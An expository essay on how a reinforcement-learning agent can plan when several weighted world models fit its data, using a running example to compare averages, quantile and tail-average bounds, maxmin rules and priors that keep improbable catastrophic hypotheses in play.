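# Keeping unlikely hypotheses in play when planning under model uncertainty

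## Planning with several weighted world models

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing what to do when several models of how the world works fit the observations so far. A doctor faces this problem when weighing two diagnoses before treatment. Much of the formal work on it is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The simple approach is for the agent to plan as though the best-fitting model were true. It can instead keep several models, give each a probability, and consult them all before acting. This takes more memory and computing time, but it is worthwhile when a model that is probably wrong would, if it were right, make the favoured plan disastrous.

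### Models, plans and weights

A world model, or hypothesis, is a complete rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. The rule has to cover histories that never happen, because planning means asking what would follow from actions the agent has not taken. A plan (the technical word is policy) is a rule too: for every history the agent might find itself with, it names an action, or odds over actions. A plan and a world model together fix the probability of every possible future, and the value of the plan under that model is the reward the agent would collect on average over those futures. For a plan π, a model ν and a history h, the definition in Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, comes to

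V(π, ν | h) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the result, so that values lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do.

Each model carries a weight, which is the probability the agent gives it: the prior weight before the data, the posterior weight after them. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. The agent multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability which that model assigned to what actually happened, then divides every product by their sum so that the weights add up to one again:

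w(ν | h) = w(ν) × P(h | ν) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

P(h | ν) covers only the world's responses, so a model gains weight for predicting what the agent's actions led to, not for predicting the actions themselves. In the terms of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an observation confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's weight, disconfirms it if it lowers the weight, and refutes it if the weight falls to zero.

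*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) defines a mixture of world models as the weighted average of their predictions. It points out that the mixture is itself a world model, so any method that plans with one model can plan with the mixture. The value of a plan under the mixture is the average of its values under the separate models, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. A standard Bayesian agent picks the plan with the highest average.

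For example, an agent might have five hypotheses, H1 to H5, and two plans: Plan A, which is routine, and Plan B, which nobody has tried. The figures below are values as just defined, on a scale that isn't limited to the range 0 to 1.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Weight × value, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.900 | 10 | 20 | 18.00 |
| H2 | 0.070 | 9 | 18 | 1.26 |
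| H3 | 0.025 | 9 | 12 | 0.30 |
| H4 | 0.004 | 8 | 5 | 0.02 |
| H5 | 0.001 | 8 | −5,000 | −5.00 |
| Weighted average | | 9.895 | 14.58 | |

Plan B is better on average and under each of H1, H2 and H3, which together hold 99.5% of the weight. An agent that planned with H1 alone would compare 20 with 10 and never consider the −5,000.

Suppose the agent can read a gauge before it chooses, and the gauge shows red with probability 0.9 if H5 is true and 0.1 otherwise. It shows red. Multiplying prior probability by the probability of red gives 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for H5 and 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999 for the other four hypotheses together. Dividing H5's product by the sum, 0.1008, gives H5 a probability of about 0.9%. The odds against H5 are still 111 to 1, but plan B's average has dropped to about −25, and plan A's is still close to 9.9.

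### Model uncertainty and chance

The weights in the table express model uncertainty, the agent's ignorance of which world model is true. The values account for chance separately: even if H1 is right, plan B may yield more than 20 on one day and less on another. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" in Swahili. Someone who knows no Swahili may well answer fifty-fifty to both questions, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no further information would tell them how the coin will land. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call ignorance epistemic uncertainty and chance aleatoric uncertainty, terms common in machine learning.

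Uncertainty about the model and randomness in the outcome are often present at once. Tossing a coin of unknown bias more times lets us estimate the bias more accurately, but it doesn't make the next toss less random. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that someone who watches a fair coin for any length of time will still be exactly 50% certain that the next toss will come up heads.

The weighted average doesn't reflect any of this. It would also be 14.58 for an agent that is sure of a single model, in which plan B loses 5,000 once in a thousand times and otherwise pays what the table gives for H1 to H4, with the same odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if it has to decide now. They reply that agents often don't have to decide now, and can instead refuse, wait, or act to find out more. Looking at the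 gauge therefore makes sense for an agent that is unsure about H5, but not for one that already knows the odds and has nothing left to find out.

However, evidence reduces model uncertainty only if it helps distinguish between the models. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations in one region are fair coin flips that don't depend on the bit, while observations in another region always equal it. After a million samples from the first region, a learner still has one full bit of uncertainty about the hidden bit, but a single sample from the second region removes all of it. If only a small fraction η of the samples comes from the second region, the learner needs on the order of 1/η samples before its uncertainty falls noticeably.

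The agent in the table is in much this position when it follows plan A. H4 and H5 both value plan A at 8. If they also agree on everything else the agent observes while following it, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number at every step, so H4's weight stays exactly four times H5's. A long run of payoffs near 10 would at least count against both of them. If H5 instead agreed with H1 about plan A, even those payoffs would leave the ratio of H1 to H5 at 900 to 1, however long the agent followed the plan.

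Economists also distinguish risk, ambiguity and misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) follows Hansen and Marinacci in defining them. Risk is chance within one fully specified belief. Ambiguity is not knowing which belief in a set is correct while trusting that one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is. Learning can turn ambiguity into risk. For example, in the marble problem from *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), revealing what the marbles in a box are worth can leave an ordinary gamble with known odds. Model uncertainty as the table presents it corresponds to ambiguity with weights added. The weights sum to one, so the agent assumes that the truth is on its list. Cohen and Hutter state this assumption, usually called realizability, explicitly.

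### Traps

The result of plan B would by itself nearly settle whether H5 is true. But if H5 is true, plan B is a trap, meaning an action whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo, and the agent learns this by carrying out the plan.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the simplest possible example. The agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state, which the paper calls a "trap", where it earns 0 forever. Now add a second possible world with a and b swapped. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart before its first move, so an algorithm that does well in one does badly in the other. There, its regret, the gap between its total reward and that of the best plan, grows in proportion to the length of its life.

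Most learning theory avoids this problem by assumption. Kosoy lists two common assumptions, that the environment contains no traps and that the world resets after each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a less obvious approach, which is to judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck with permanently low reward succeeds, because every action available to it is equally bad. Resets are a reasonable assumption for a program learning a video game, but a self-driving car, in their example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

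When these assumptions are false, thorough exploration can destroy an agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform close to the best still possible in any computable world, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Suppose such an agent tried some course of action only a finite number of times, though it kept having the chance. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has met, but where one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would fall short in that world, so to meet the guarantee it has to keep trying everything forever. If one of the things it tries destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

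The exact conclusion is that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to reach destruction, which the paper counts as incapacity. This assumes that the real world has no path to near-maximal reward forever. The theorem concerns the infinite long run, so it can't be used to predict when a particular machine will be destroyed or incapacitated. It does show that an agent with one life can't count on enough trial and error to sort the good plans from the bad. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a sufficient height would enable him to fly. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

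A Bayesian agent that maximises the weighted average may eventually stop exploring, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent puts half its prior weight on the date never arriving. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an average value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. After a failed attempt at step 100, the weight on "never" has risen to at least 102/103, and one more attempt has an average value of at most about 0.46. The agent therefore takes the certain 0.5 from then on. This is sensible, but it depends entirely on the weights, and with the weights in the table the same kind of agent chooses plan B.

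### What the least likely hypothesis decides

Plan B has the higher average by a seemingly comfortable margin, 14.58 to 9.895. If the agent deletes H5 to save effort and rescales the other four weights, plan B's average rises to about 19.6 and plan A's hardly changes. Plan B now looks twice as good as plan A, and the calculation no longer includes the possible loss of 5,000.

Moving weight the other way, from H1 to H5, has a much larger effect. Each 0.001 of weight moved lowers plan B's expected value by 5.02 points (the 20 it would have earned under H1 plus the 5,000 it loses under H5, both times 0.001) and plan A's by only 0.002. Plan B's lead of 4.685 points disappears once about 0.00093 has moved, which brings H5's weight to roughly 0.19%. The choice therefore depends on whether H5's weight should be one in a thousand or one in five hundred, and it is hard to see what data could support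 either figure when nobody has run plan B.

An agent that plans with several weighted models must first give each hypothesis a starting weight, including those it thinks barely possible. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights. The agent must then update the weights as data arrive, preferably without neglecting H5 just because all the data came from plan A. Next it has to shorten the list, either by dropping hypotheses below a fixed weight or by keeping only the heaviest ones that together cover enough of the total. It must score each plan over the remaining hypotheses, perhaps by using the average or a deliberately low estimate. A cautious score may reject every plan, so the agent needs a fallback. The procedure must also be practical to compute. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), naive updating takes time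 at least proportional to the number of models for each new piece of experience, and Cohen and Hutter concede that in their very general setting they cannot ensure that computing the posterior weights is tractable.

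## Why the highest average can mislead, and which lower bound to use instead

The agent in the running example compares only two plans, but most planners compare far more. The more plans an agent compares, the less it should trust the winning plan's estimate, because that plan probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The main reason to rank plans by a lower bound, a deliberately low estimate of their value, instead of by their average is that the agent can put little trust in its weights. The optimizer's curse is often given as a reason too, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

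### How picking the best estimate creates a bias

Suppose an agent estimates the values of several equally good plans. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which measures their typical size. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the average size of this overestimate: 0.56σ with two plans, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.51σ for 100 plans and 3.24σ for 1,000. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives an everyday example, in which the supermarket checkout lane you pick tends to be slower than you expected.

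The bias doesn't depend on normal errors, or on independent ones. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and let t be the plan with the top estimate and b the plan that is truly best. Then

V(t) − μ(t) ≥ V(t) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than t's. If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity, the agent's disappointment, averages at least zero.

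Expected disappointment is largest when the plans are equally good. It shrinks as their true values move apart, because the best plan is more often chosen on merit, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their original simulation. With three plans whose true values are one σ apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54σ, not the 0.22σ given in the 2006 paper. At two σ apart, it is 0.21σ rather than 0.05σ, even though the agent picks the best plan 92% of the time.

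Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks that plan. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen plan's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. An agent that evaluates all its plans with the same world models will have many shared errors. A model that overestimates every plan about equally does little harm to the ranking. In the running example, a mistake about H5's weight is not shared in this way, because it affects the estimate for plan B but barely changes the estimate for plan A.

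Planning over many steps adds another source of bias. The agent has to work out what it would choose at each later point, then average over the ways it might get there. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance leads to one of several situations, each with two options. If the agent picks the option with the higher estimate in every situation and then averages those same estimates, it systematically overvalues the whole tree. He stresses that the agent's decisions may still be good, even though its forecast of how well they will turn out is wrong.

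A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* goes a little further and says that if some options are better than others, an optimizer will be disappointed but will still get better results on average than somebody who doesn't optimize. That is usually true when the errors are all about the same size, but it can fail when they aren't. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gives an example. Ten boxes contain gold coins. The first is accurately labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each of their labels was made by rolling two twenty-sided dice and adding the difference, which could be negative, to 45. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, slightly less than the 45.5 that a random pick would bring on average.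 This kind of mistake is typical with dice like these, because the accurate box has the highest label only about 4% of the time.

### Correcting the estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement. The agent first writes down a prior for the true values and a description of how accurate its estimates are. When the estimates come in, it applies Bayes' rule, and then it ranks the plans by their posterior means, the average true value of each plan given everything the agent has seen. If the prior and the errors are both normal, with prior mean m and prior standard deviation s, this comes to

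posterior mean = m + s² ÷ (s² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

A precise estimate barely moves. A noisy one moves most of the way back to the prior mean.

For the dice, σ is about 8.2 coins, and we can treat their errors as roughly normal. If the chooser expects boxes to hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the box labelled 60 has a posterior mean of about 49.1, so the accurate box, at 50, is the better choice. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the posterior mean is 54.0, and the chooser takes the box labelled 60. The choice changes at a prior standard deviation of about 5.8. The remedy works, but its recommendation depends on the prior standard deviation, and Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian solution because it isn't clear where such distributions come from.

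With nine similar boxes, a planner can fit the prior to the labels themselves. The labels average 48.6 and vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone, which suggests that the true numbers hardly differ. With the fitted prior, the estimate for the box marked 60 is about 49.4, again below 50. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical modelling, and Gelman and his co-authors also proposed it for decision trees, a year after Smith and Winkler's paper appeared. It requires a group of comparable options, which an untried plan such as B may not have.

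### Ranking plans by a high-confidence bound

Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, proposed a different response in 2023. He argued that an agent that maximises the average in effect searches for its own mistakes. It tries the plan it overrates most, discovers the error, and moves on to the next, which is a poor strategy when one of the plans might be fatal. Instead, the agent should consider the whole spread of values that its hypotheses give each plan, and rank plans by a value it is confident they will exceed.

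The right confidence level for the lower bound depends on how many options the agent is comparing. Dearnaley considers an agent choosing among about 500,000 candidate goals whose values are unrelated. Each goal has its own mean and standard deviation, which makes roughly a million uncertain quantities. If none of them dominates, he proposes that the agent optimise a 99.9999% lower bound, the value a goal has a one-in-a-million chance of falling below. He calls the rule a straw man and expects a statistician could improve it. He also says that half a million unrelated goals is an extreme case, since real uncertainties overlap and leave far fewer independent ones.

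The size of the penalty is still reasonable. For normal errors, a 99.9999% bound lies 4.75σ below the estimate, and the winner's estimate among 500,000 equally good plans is too high by about 4.7σ on average. Subtracting 4.75σ from every plan leaves the ranking unchanged if σ is the same for all of them, so the bound changes the choice only when some plans are more uncertain than others.

Such bounds are also a reason to keep unlikely hypotheses, because a bound can't reflect a hypothesis that the agent has deleted. Dearnaley suggests that an agent that often needs 99.99% bounds should keep any hypothesis with a plausibility of at least about 0.01%. That agent would keep H5, which has a plausibility of 0.1%.

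His illustration has two actions. The safe one almost certainly pays 1. The other is a gamble: under a hypothesis with a weight of about 1% it is lethal, with a value of −1,000,000,000, and under a hypothesis with a weight of about 99% it pays a great deal. Dearnaley gives the payoff as 10,000,002 and the average as about 1.98. With weights of exactly 1% and 99%, though, the average is about −100,000, and an agent that maximised it would have no trouble refusing. A payoff of 10,101,012 gives the example he wanted:

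0.99 × 10,101,012 − 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1.88

The gamble now beats the safe action by 0.88, but raising the weight of the lethal hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.0100000009 eliminates that lead. An error of about one part in a billion reverses the choice, and nobody knows the probability of a theory about the world to nine or ten decimal places. Any lower bound stricter than 99% values the gamble at minus a billion, so the agent chooses the safe action. Dearnaley would then have the agent look for a way to find out which hypothesis is right that takes few resources, since the gamble may be worth ten million.

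### Why a correct average needs no correction

A Bayesian can object that none of this supports using lower bounds, because an accurate average removes the optimizer's curse. Suppose the agent's prior is correct. Once the agent has its data, the posterior means are fixed, and so is the choice of the plan with the highest one. That plan's posterior mean is by definition the average of its true value given the data, so the expected disappointment is zero whatever the data. This holds however many plans the agent compares and however much they differ in uncertainty. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's point that the agent should reason from the estimates, because it knows those and not the true values when it decides.

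Plan B's 14.58 is a posterior mean, so it already counts the loss of 5,000 at the weight the agent thinks it deserves. If that weight is right, an agent that prefers plan A corrects for a bias that doesn't exist and gives up 4.685 points on average each time it faces such a choice. The same argument applies to the corrected gamble. Its average is fragile but can still be the best estimate available, and an error in the weight could just as easily make the gamble look worse than it is.

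The objection is right that a lower bound isn't needed to correct the bias from choosing among many plans, since posterior means do that without giving up any value. But it depends on the prior being correct and on the values already reflecting how bad every outcome is. Anyone who wants a lower bound has to reject one of these assumptions or admit to disliking this kind of uncertainty for its own sake.

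### What a lower bound protects against

The best reason not to rely on the highest average is that the weights behind it may be wrong. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, also from 2023, Dearnaley says that no real agent can compute an ideal prior, so its starting weights are informed guesses. This matters little after a few good updates, because the data soon outweigh the guess. Until then, he suggests that the agent use a range of priors, update all of them, and judge each plan by the least favourable result. When the agent knows the odds, it can choose by the ordinary average. He allows the same for a well-tested model with one unknown parameter in a narrow range, if there is no reason to favour any part of the range.

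The data don't outweigh the guess about H5's weight, because observations of plan A may never distinguish H5 from its neighbours. Suppose the agent knows only that this weight is between 0.0005 and 0.002, with H1's weight making up the difference. Plan B's average then falls from 17.09 to 9.56 as H5's weight rises, while plan A's stays at about 9.89. An agent that compares the plans' lowest averages picks plan A by a small margin.

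Wrong weights also bring the curse back. If each of a thousand plans would be disastrous under a different unlikely hypothesis, and the agent has guessed the hypotheses' weights with errors in both directions, the plan with the highest average will tend to be one whose disaster the agent has given too little weight. This happens even if the errors roughly cancel out over all the plans. The relevant weight may be as likely to be too high as too low for a plan picked in advance, but not for one picked because its average was highest. A good hierarchical prior over the weights would also correct for this, if the agent had one.

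Irreversible loss is a weaker reason to use a lower bound than it seems. If −5,000 already includes everything the agent forgoes by falling into a trap, the average has counted the trap once, and a bound that penalises it again needs further justification. Irreversibility matters more because it stops the agent from correcting its mistakes. An agent that wrongly avoids plan B loses a few points each time and can change its mind when it learns more, but an agent that wrongly tries plan B can't undo the choice. People usually defend a rough prior by saying that experience will correct it, but that defence fails for plan B, where the prior is roughest. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the argument from wrong weights, but adds little if the weights are right.

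The remaining reason is a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which many people have even when they have no idea whether the unknown odds are better or worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and decision theorists have built rules on it. An agent can follow such a rule without believing that its weights are wrong in any particular direction.

### Four ways to score a plan

The scores below all use the same five weights and ten values. Each value is a plan's average result under one hypothesis. This already accounts for chance within a model, so only uncertainty about the model can lower a score. If the agent were sure of a single model with the same odds, every score would be 14.58 for plan B.

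| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.895 | 14.58 | B |
| 99% lower bound | 9 | 12 | B |
| 99.95% lower bound | 8 | −5,000 | A |
| Average over the worst 1% | 8.5 | −492 | A |
| Minimum over H1 to H5 | 8 | −5,000 | A |
| Minimum over H1 to H3 | 9 | 12 | B |

The average uses every number in the table, which helps when those numbers are reliable. Its weakness here is that the choice changes when H5's weight reaches about 0.19%. When the stakes are large enough, a tiny probability can also determine the choice by itself, a problem shared by most cautious scores.

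The 99% lower bound is a quantile, or cut-off point. To find it, the agent lists the hypotheses from worst to best for the plan and adds up their weights until the total passes 1%. For plan B, H5 and H4 together make 0.5% and H3 takes the total to 3%, so the bound is H3's value, 12. The disaster under H5 doesn't show up in this bound, and wouldn't even if the loss were five billion, because a quantile ignores how bad the values beyond the cut-off are. At 99.95%, the cut-off falls inside H5 and the score drops to −5,000. At 99.7%, between the two, plan B scores 5 and plan A scores 8, so the agent avoids plan B because of H4, but the disaster under H5 still doesn't show up in the score. An agent that uses quantiles needs to know in advance roughly how improbable the important disasters are.

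The tail average, which goes by the name CVaR (conditional value at risk) in finance, repairs this by averaging everything beyond the cut-off. The worst 1% for plan B consists of all of H5, all of H4 and 0.5 percentage points of H3:

(0.001 × −5,000 + 0.004 × 5 + 0.005 × 12) ÷ 0.01 = −492

For plan A the same calculation gives 8.5. The score now reflects both the size of the loss and its probability. It is also much less sensitive to H5's weight than the average is. If the agent moves weight from H5 to H1, plan A keeps the higher tail average until H5's weight falls to about 1.2 in a million. The choice of tail fraction hardly matters either, since plan A scores higher for any tail up to about the worst 53%. With a tail of 100%, the score is the same as the average.

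The minimum over a kept set, the hypotheses that the agent still consults, does not depend on their weights, which is convenient when the weights are guesses. But as long as the agent keeps H5, it sets plan B's minimum, whether its weight is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The agent must instead judge which hypotheses to keep, and that choice can change which plan it picks. If it drops only H5, plan B's minimum rises to 5, which is still below plan A's 8. If it also drops H4, plan B's minimum is 12 and plan A's is 9, so it picks plan B.

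The minimum can also exaggerate how badly an ignorant agent is likely to do. Dearnaley makes this objection with the example of a multiple-choice test with five options per question. A candidate who knows nothing and guesses will score about 20%. To score 0%, a candidate has to know the answers and avoid them. He argues that mistaken beliefs usually push results towards what random action would produce, and seldom towards the worst imaginable outcome, unless a capable opponent is arranging things. In most settings, random action does badly enough that assuming a random result and assuming the worst one lead to the same conclusion.

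Some planners soften the minimum by mixing it with the maximum. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, use a mixture named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

score = (1 − α) × lowest average + α × highest average

The number α, from 0 to 1, sets how optimistic the agent is. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 0 and 10. The agent knows that the first has at least a 10% chance and the second at least 30%, but not how the remaining 60% is divided between them. The average value then lies between 3 and 9, and with α at one half the action scores 6. In the running example, the agent chooses plan B only if α exceeds 0.998 when all five hypotheses are kept, but an α of 0.23 is enough when H5 is dropped.

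Beard and colleagues estimate the set of possible models from samples, with a margin of error on each probability, and build the mixture into a program that plans routes. Their lowest average allows the worst model to change at every step, which is more pessimistic than assuming that one unfavourable model is true throughout. In one of their test maps, a tunnel, the agent starts near a small reward, and a better one lies farther away than it can plan. The cautious agent avoids the unknown part of the map and stays near the small reward, while the optimistic agent explores and collects more. Across their tests, caution did well where samples were informative, and optimism could do better where the world was complex and each sample revealed little. The tunnel shows that minimum rules can lose reward by keeping the agent where it is, but this differs from plan B, where the danger comes from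 moving.

### Minimum rules and ambiguity aversion

The decision-theoretic case for minimum rules starts from choices that no single set of weights can explain. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, but the second suggests that they think it is more likely. Both preferred bets have known odds, one in three for the first and two in three for the second.

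A person who judges each bet by its worst case across every possible mix of black and yellow will choose this way. Red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix, while black's probability could be zero. "Black or yellow" always wins with probability 2/3, while the probability for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982, reprinted 2012), reject the view that a single probability measure can represent what a decision maker knows. Under their rule, the agent first discards the probability assignments it considers too unreliable. It then finds each option's lowest expected value under the remaining assignments and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The agent chooses how strict to be. A stricter standard of reliability leaves fewer assignments and makes the choice less cautious, but it risks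 discarding the correct assignment.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived a similar rule from conditions on preferences. Some of the conditions are standard, for instance that preferences are complete and transitive. Two of them do the real work:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if someone is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of the two is at least as good to them as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, a person might value a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the two gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and uncertainty aversion lets the person like that better.
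- *Certainty-independence*: mixing both options with the same sure payoff never changes which of them is preferred. Ordinary expected-utility theory demands this for mixing with any third option, including uncertain ones that could act as a hedge.

Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as though they had a closed, convex set of probability distributions (often called a credal set) and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Apart from a trivial case, the preferences determine the set uniquely. But the theorem only describes how such a person chooses. It doesn't establish which set the designer of an agent should use, or that the agent should satisfy uncertainty aversion.

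Most of the scores in the table are versions of this rule. The average uses a set containing one weighting. The minimum over a kept set allows every weighting of the kept hypotheses. The average over the worst 1% lies between these two. It equals the lowest average the agent can get by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by any factor up to 100 while keeping the total at one. For plan B, this means raising H5 to 10% and H4 to 40% and giving the remaining 50% to H3, for an average of −492 again. The quantile is the exception, because no set of weightings reproduces it.

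Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a smooth alternative in 2005. Their agent keeps its weights, but before averaging, it passes the plan's value under each hypothesis through a curve that flattens as values rise, so bad hypotheses count for more than their weight. A straight line gives the ordinary average, and an extremely bent curve approaches the minimum. With the curve −exp(−value/k), a larger k makes the agent less cautious. Plan A is worth about 9.9 at both k = 10,000 and k = 1,000. At k = 10,000, plan B is as good as a sure 13.1, so the agent still prefers it. At k = 1,000, plan B is as bad as a sure loss of about 120, so the agent prefers plan A. No hypothesis has an absolute veto under this rule, and deleting one of negligible weight changes the score very little unless its losses are enormous. The designer still has to supply weights, and also has to choose a curve.

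Defenders of expected utility reply that an agent should treat ignorance the same way as chance. If losing 5,000 is worse than the figure suggests, they argue, the agent should give that outcome a lower value, and the average will again be the correct score. If the agent is unsure of its weights, it can assign weights to the possible weights too. Suppose it thinks 0.0005 and 0.002 are equally likely to be the right weight for H5. For a single choice, only their average of 0.00125 matters, which puts plan B at about 13.3, still well ahead of plan A.

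They also argue that minimum rules make an agent change its mind in ways it could have foreseen. Someone holds a bet on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn and hears after the draw that the ball isn't yellow. If they update every distribution in their set, the chance that the ball is black may now be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the chance that it is red is at least 1/3. They would then pay to swap their bet for "red or yellow", which they turned down before the draw. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won, so they would have had no reason to pay to swap back. An agent that foresees this may even pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow. It can avoid the problem by committing to a complete plan in advance or by updating its set in some other way, but either solution gives up something that a Bayesian with a single prior keeps.

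These replies are strong against ambiguity aversion as a taste, at least for anyone designing an agent from scratch, who has no obvious reason to build the taste in. But they don't settle what to do about wrong weights. The figure of 13.3 depends on treating 0.0005 and 0.002 as equally likely, which is as much a guess as the original 0.001. If someone can defend a weight for H5 to within a factor of about two, the average is the better score. Otherwise, the tail average is probably the most reasonable of the four, because it accounts for the size of the loss and doesn't need nearly as accurate a weight for H5.

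## Giving unlikely hypotheses a starting weight and updating without losing them

The tail average still favours plan A if the agent sets H5's weight several hundred times too low, but not if it sets the weight to zero. A weight of zero stays at zero, even after a thousand red readings of the gauge. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule never to assign a prior probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley would have kept a probability of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because if he had started at zero, even samples brought back by astronauts couldn't have changed his mind.

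### Choosing the starting weights

Cromwell's rule requires only that a hypothesis's weight be above zero. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which gives each of n hypotheses a weight of 1/n. It makes sense when nobody has grounds for favouring one hypothesis over another. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how an agent could block actions that might do harm. Its simulation of a gambling machine with ten levers uses a uniform prior. The payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten bits, drawn at random, so each of the 1,024 possible strings starts with a weight of 1/1,024.

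The five hypotheses in the running example have no such symmetry. A uniform prior would give H5 a weight of 20% and plan B an average of −989. If the designer then split H1 into 996 versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, H5 would be one of 1,000 hypotheses and its weight would fall back to one in a thousand. H5's weight under a uniform prior therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. A uniform prior is also impossible for an infinite list of hypotheses, because equal positive weights would add to infinity.

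A complexity prior can assign weights to an infinite list of hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2 to the power −L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's predictions. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and using it to predict over all computable hypotheses is called Solomonoff induction. The prior satisfies Cromwell's rule for every hypothesis that a program can express, and it penalises hypotheses that merely memorise the data.

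However, a program's length depends on the programming language. Changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence will outweigh, but the choice can still matter when evidence is scarce. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a complexity prior as an example for an agent that learns to imitate a person. They concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing the language, and that the prior doesn't seem to solve the old problem of where priors should come from. In the running example, plan A overtakes plan B when H5's weight rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%, a change of less than one bit, and no one can justify a choice of language that precisely.

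The designer can also ask experts for the weights, since they may know things that program lengths don't reflect, such as how often comparable untried plans have ended badly. Bengio and colleagues describe a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. Giving the members equal weights amounts to a vote, which the member with the correct theory may lose. Since some members are wiser than others, the weights should reflect how plausible each theory is. But people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. An expert who calls H5 "practically impossible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and might even write zero.

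A designer can combine these priors. An equal mix of expert weights and a complexity prior gives every hypothesis at least half the weight that either would give it alone. Mixing in a small uniform share removes any zeros. If 0.1% of the total weight is split equally among the five hypotheses, each starts with at least 0.0002. A 1% share would raise that minimum to 0.002, which is enough by itself to make the agent reject plan B.

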